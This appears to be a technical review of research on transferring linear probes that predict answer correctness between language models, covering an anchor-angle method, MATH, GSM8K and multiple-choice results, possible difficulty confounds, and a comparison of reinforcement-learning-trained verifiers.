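Bakker and Louizos avoid the mismatch between models by describing each hidden state through its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors.

1. Choose k anchors, such as 300 problems from the MATH training set, and run them through every model.
2. For each model, join an example's hidden states from all L layers end to end:

   g(x) = [h₁(x), h₂(x), ..., h_L(x)]

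3. Compute the angle between this long vector and the corresponding vector for each anchor aᵢ:

   rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

4. Train a linear probe on the k angles r₁(x), ..., r_k(x) instead of on the hidden state.

For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) has 131,072 entries. Another model's g(x) may be longer or shorter, but 300 anchors always give 300 angles, and the 17th angle refers to the same anchor problem for every model. To use the probe on a new model, a developer only has to run the anchors through that model, which requires no labels.

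Suppose one model's vectors have two entries, with two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new example at (2, 1). The angles between the example and the anchors are about 27° and 63°. In a second model, whose vectors have three entries, the same anchors lie at (0, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 0), and the same example lies at (0, 5, 10). The angles are again about 27° and 63°, so a probe trained on the first model's angles would give the same score on the second.

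This works because rotating all the vectors, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the angles between them unchanged. But real models don't differ by a simple rotation, so the method works only to the extent that two models arrange examples in a similar pattern.

Bakker and Louizos tested this assumption by hiding which anchor was which. They took 600 prompts from a safety dataset, computed all the angles between them in each of two models, and had an algorithm match the prompts using only these angles. It matched 20.7% of them correctly, averaged over two datasets and four pairs of models, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Probes moved with the algorithm's matches had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 with the true matches. The two models in a pair therefore arrange the prompts similarly, especially if they belong to the same family. On one dataset,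 the algorithm correctly matched 47% of prompts between models from the same family and 5% between models from different families.

Two models could arrange prompts similarly without representing correctness similarly. For example, both could place geometry problems near each other even if neither represents whether its solution is right.

Probes trained on angles also transfer better when a model changes. In the fine-tuning experiment with the two Qwen2.5 models, their AUC fell by at most 0.042 on the smaller model and 0.012 on the larger one.

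### Predicting success on MATH

For mathematics, Bakker and Louizos used four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model wrote one solution to each problem. They averaged each layer's hidden states over the first 64, 128 or 256 tokens, converted the averages to angles, and trained a probe to predict whether the finished solution would be right. They trained on 2,000 MATH problems and tested on MATH-500. They chose 128 tokens as the main setting before training any probes.

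Each model served in turn as the target, with the other three as sources. The simplest measure of transfer is the average AUC of the three source probes on the target. The researchers also tested each probe on the other two source models and chose the one that did best. They call this calibration, although it doesn't adjust any probabilities. It needs labeled answers from all three source models but none from the target.

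| Probe | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on the target | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.766 |
| Angles, trained on the target | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Angles, moved, average of three sources | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Angles, moved, selected source | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.767 |

At 128 tokens, the selected probe achieves 88% of the margin above chance of the same kind of probe trained on the target. Without the selection step, transferred probes achieve 79%.

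The selected probe also matches the standard probe trained on the target, 0.780 against 0.779. This comparison favors the selected probe, because its angles use all layers, while the standard probe uses hidden states from only one. Comparing it with the angle probe trained on the target is fairer.

AUC also understates the loss from transfer in some uses. If a developer allows 10% of wrong solutions to pass as right, the angle probe trained on the target model passes 49% of the right solutions, and the one transferred from another model passes 39%.

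The reported standard errors, about 0.005 at 128 tokens, cover variation in the source data and the choice of anchors but not in the test problems. The test set has fewer than 100 wrong solutions from each of the three stronger models. By a rough calculation, the standard error of a single model's AUC is 0.02 to 0.03. The average over four models varies less, but differences of about 0.01 in the table could still be due to chance.

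### Changing the model and the dataset together

Bakker and Louizos also applied the MATH probes to GSM8K, keeping the MATH anchors. The AUCs at 128 tokens were:

| Probe trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard, same model | 0.630 |
| Angles, same model | 0.753 |
| Angles, different model, selected source | 0.705 |

Most of the drop in performance comes from changing the dataset. Changing the model as well lowers performance by another 0.05, and the probe still beats a standard probe tested on the model it was trained on. There is no probe trained on GSM8K for comparison, so part of the drop from MATH to GSM8K may reflect a weaker signal on GSM8K. The four models solve 82% to 94% of the GSM8K problems in this test, which leaves few wrong solutions to detect.

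Within a single model, replacing thousands of hidden-state entries with 300 angles improves a probe's transfer between datasets by 0.12. Cho and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reduced hidden states to five numbers, possibly for the same reason.

### Could shared difficulty explain the transfer?

Problem difficulty could explain much of this success. All four models attempted the same 500 problems, and a problem that is hard for one model is probably hard for the others. A probe that had learned only to recognize hard problems could therefore work on another model without detecting anything about the solutions.

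Differences in problem difficulty alone can produce an AUC of this size. Suppose a model solves 98% of the easier half of the problems and 62% of the harder half, for an overall accuracy of 80%. A score that only separates the two halves would have an AUC of 0.78, the same as the transferred probe's. Three of the four models solve between 80% and 85% of the MATH-500 problems in the test.

This explanation is more plausible because each coordinate is an angle that measures how closely the start of a solution resembles one of 300 other MATH problems. If a new solution's hidden states are close to those for difficult geometry problems, a probe can predict failure from the subject and level alone.

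The timing also suggests that the target-trained angle probe does not rely mainly on errors in the working. If it did, its AUC should rise as the model writes more. But the AUC is already 0.813 after 64 tokens, when the model has often done little more than restate the problem and set up an approach, and another 192 tokens do not improve it. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that their probe became more accurate as the model approached an intermediate answer.

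The timing evidence isn't conclusive, for two reasons. Averaging over all tokens dilutes any signal in the latest ones. Also, some solutions finish before 256 tokens and seem to drop out of the test, which may remove easy problems and make the remaining ones harder to tell apart.

Bakker and Louizos do not control for difficulty, either in their main MATH results or in the appendices on them. Each model wrote only one solution per problem, so they could not compute a within-problem AUC. Three checks would help:

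- Use a source model's success or failure on each test problem to predict the target's. If this works as well as the moved probe, the target's hidden states may add nothing.
- Compute the AUC separately within each of MATH's five difficulty levels.
- Have the target write several solutions to each problem and test whether the moved probe ranks the right ones higher.

The first two need no new solutions, but the third is the strongest check.

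A probe that measured only difficulty could still help a developer decide which problems to send to a stronger model.

### The fifth model

Bakker and Louizos then tested their MATH probes on gpt-oss-20b, a model they had not used to train or select the probes. The AUC was 0.524, barely above chance. A probe trained on gpt-oss-20b itself reached 0.787, so the failure was not due to a lack of signal in that model.

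Bakker and Louizos note that gpt-oss-20b is the only model in this test with a mixture-of-experts architecture, where each token passes through only some parts of the network. They don't claim that this caused the failure. Probes for multiple-choice questions transferred to gpt-oss-20b without difficulty, so its architecture does not prevent transfer in general.

Another possible cause is that gpt-oss-20b writes a reasoning trace before its solution, whereas the other four models start with the solution. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, so its first 128 tokens probably came from the trace. This would not affect the multiple-choice probes, because they read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Moving a probe between two reasoning models would test this explanation.

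Whatever its cause, the failure matters for probes on reasoning traces, because probes transferred successfully among the four models that wrote ordinary solutions, but transfer failed for the one reasoning model. This result does not count against the difficulty explanation, since a probe that detects difficulty would also fail to transfer if the two models represented difficulty in different coordinates.

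### Multiple-choice questions

The study's highest transfer scores come from multiple-choice questions, where the probes predict which option is correct rather than whether the model's own answer is correct. These scores are therefore less informative about correctness than they seem. The table gives results for the two-option versions of three datasets, averaged over six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

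| Dataset | Models' accuracy | AUC, trained on the target | AUC, moved with source selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 68.8% | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU, miscellaneous questions | 87.4% | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 95.8% | 0.994 | 0.993 |

Probes transfer almost perfectly between models on datasets where the models usually answer correctly, and much worse on TruthfulQA. Across all 36 combinations of model and dataset, Bakker and Louizos found a rank correlation of 0.976 between a model's accuracy and the AUC of probes transferred to it. The clearest failure was Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, where the model chose the correct option 55.8% of the time. Probes from the other five models averaged an AUC of 0.464 there, although the model's own probe worked well.

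A simple explanation is that the transferred probes mostly detect which option the model is about to choose. Probes trained to predict that choice transfer with AUCs of 0.98 or more. A probe that detected only the choice would identify the correct option very well for a model that is right 96% of the time, but would have an AUC of only about 0.56 for one that is right 56% of the time. A shared representation of the chosen option would therefore be almost enough to produce the correlation with accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern between datasets, where probes for the model's verdict on its answer transferred much better than probes for the answer's correctness.

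The same explanation could explain why a probe transferred well from a small model to a large one, but not the reverse. On questions from all subjects in MMLU, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of the large model's own probe. The large model's probe had an AUC of only 0.505 on the small model. Even the small model's own probe reached only 0.682, so there was less to detect. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the large model's probe may instead rely on richer distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently.

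Transfer was less reliable for probes that detect unsafe responses. Among the six models, the selected probes scored 0.864 and 0.836 on two datasets, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained on the target model. On three models outside that group, the scores ranged from 0.575 to 0.876. Some of these scores are very uncertain because the newer models wrote few unsafe responses. Still, like the MATH result, they suggest that a probe that transfers well within one group of models may not work on a model outside it.

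### One model reading another's trace

Liang and colleagues tested four models on AIME 2024 to see whether CLUE, their method based on average hidden states, could rank one model's traces using another model's hidden states. Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, while DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B had been trained to imitate worked solutions.

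On AIME 2024, CLUE reached 80.0% accuracy when it ranked DeepSeek-7B's traces using Nemotron-1.5B's hidden states, compared with 76.7% for majority voting. When it ranked Qwen3-4B's traces using Polaris-4B's hidden states, accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 80.0% using Qwen3-4B's own. The baselines differ, but each gain is one problem out of 30.

Liang and colleagues conclude that models trained with reinforcement learning are "inherently stronger verifiers, both for themselves and others". Two gains of one problem each are weak support for this. The four models also differ in size and training data, so even a large difference might not be due to reinforcement learning.

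The main results don't show a consistent advantage for reinforcement learning either. They compare a majority vote over all 64 traces with a vote among the 16 that CLUE ranked highest using each model's own hidden states.

| Model | Training | Problems gained, AIME 2024 | Problems gained, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 4 | 2 |
| Polaris-4B | Reinforcement learning | 0 | 1 |
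| DeepSeek-8B | Imitation | 1 | 1 |

Nemotron-1.5B fits the claim, but it is also the weakest of the three at solving the problems, so a better ranking can help it more. DeepSeek-8B, which was trained by imitation, gains slightly more than Polaris-4B.

A better test would give the same traces to one model before and after reinforcement learning, using several hundred problems rather than 30. With the traces and model size held constant, a difference in how well the two versions ranked the traces would be much easier to attribute to the training.
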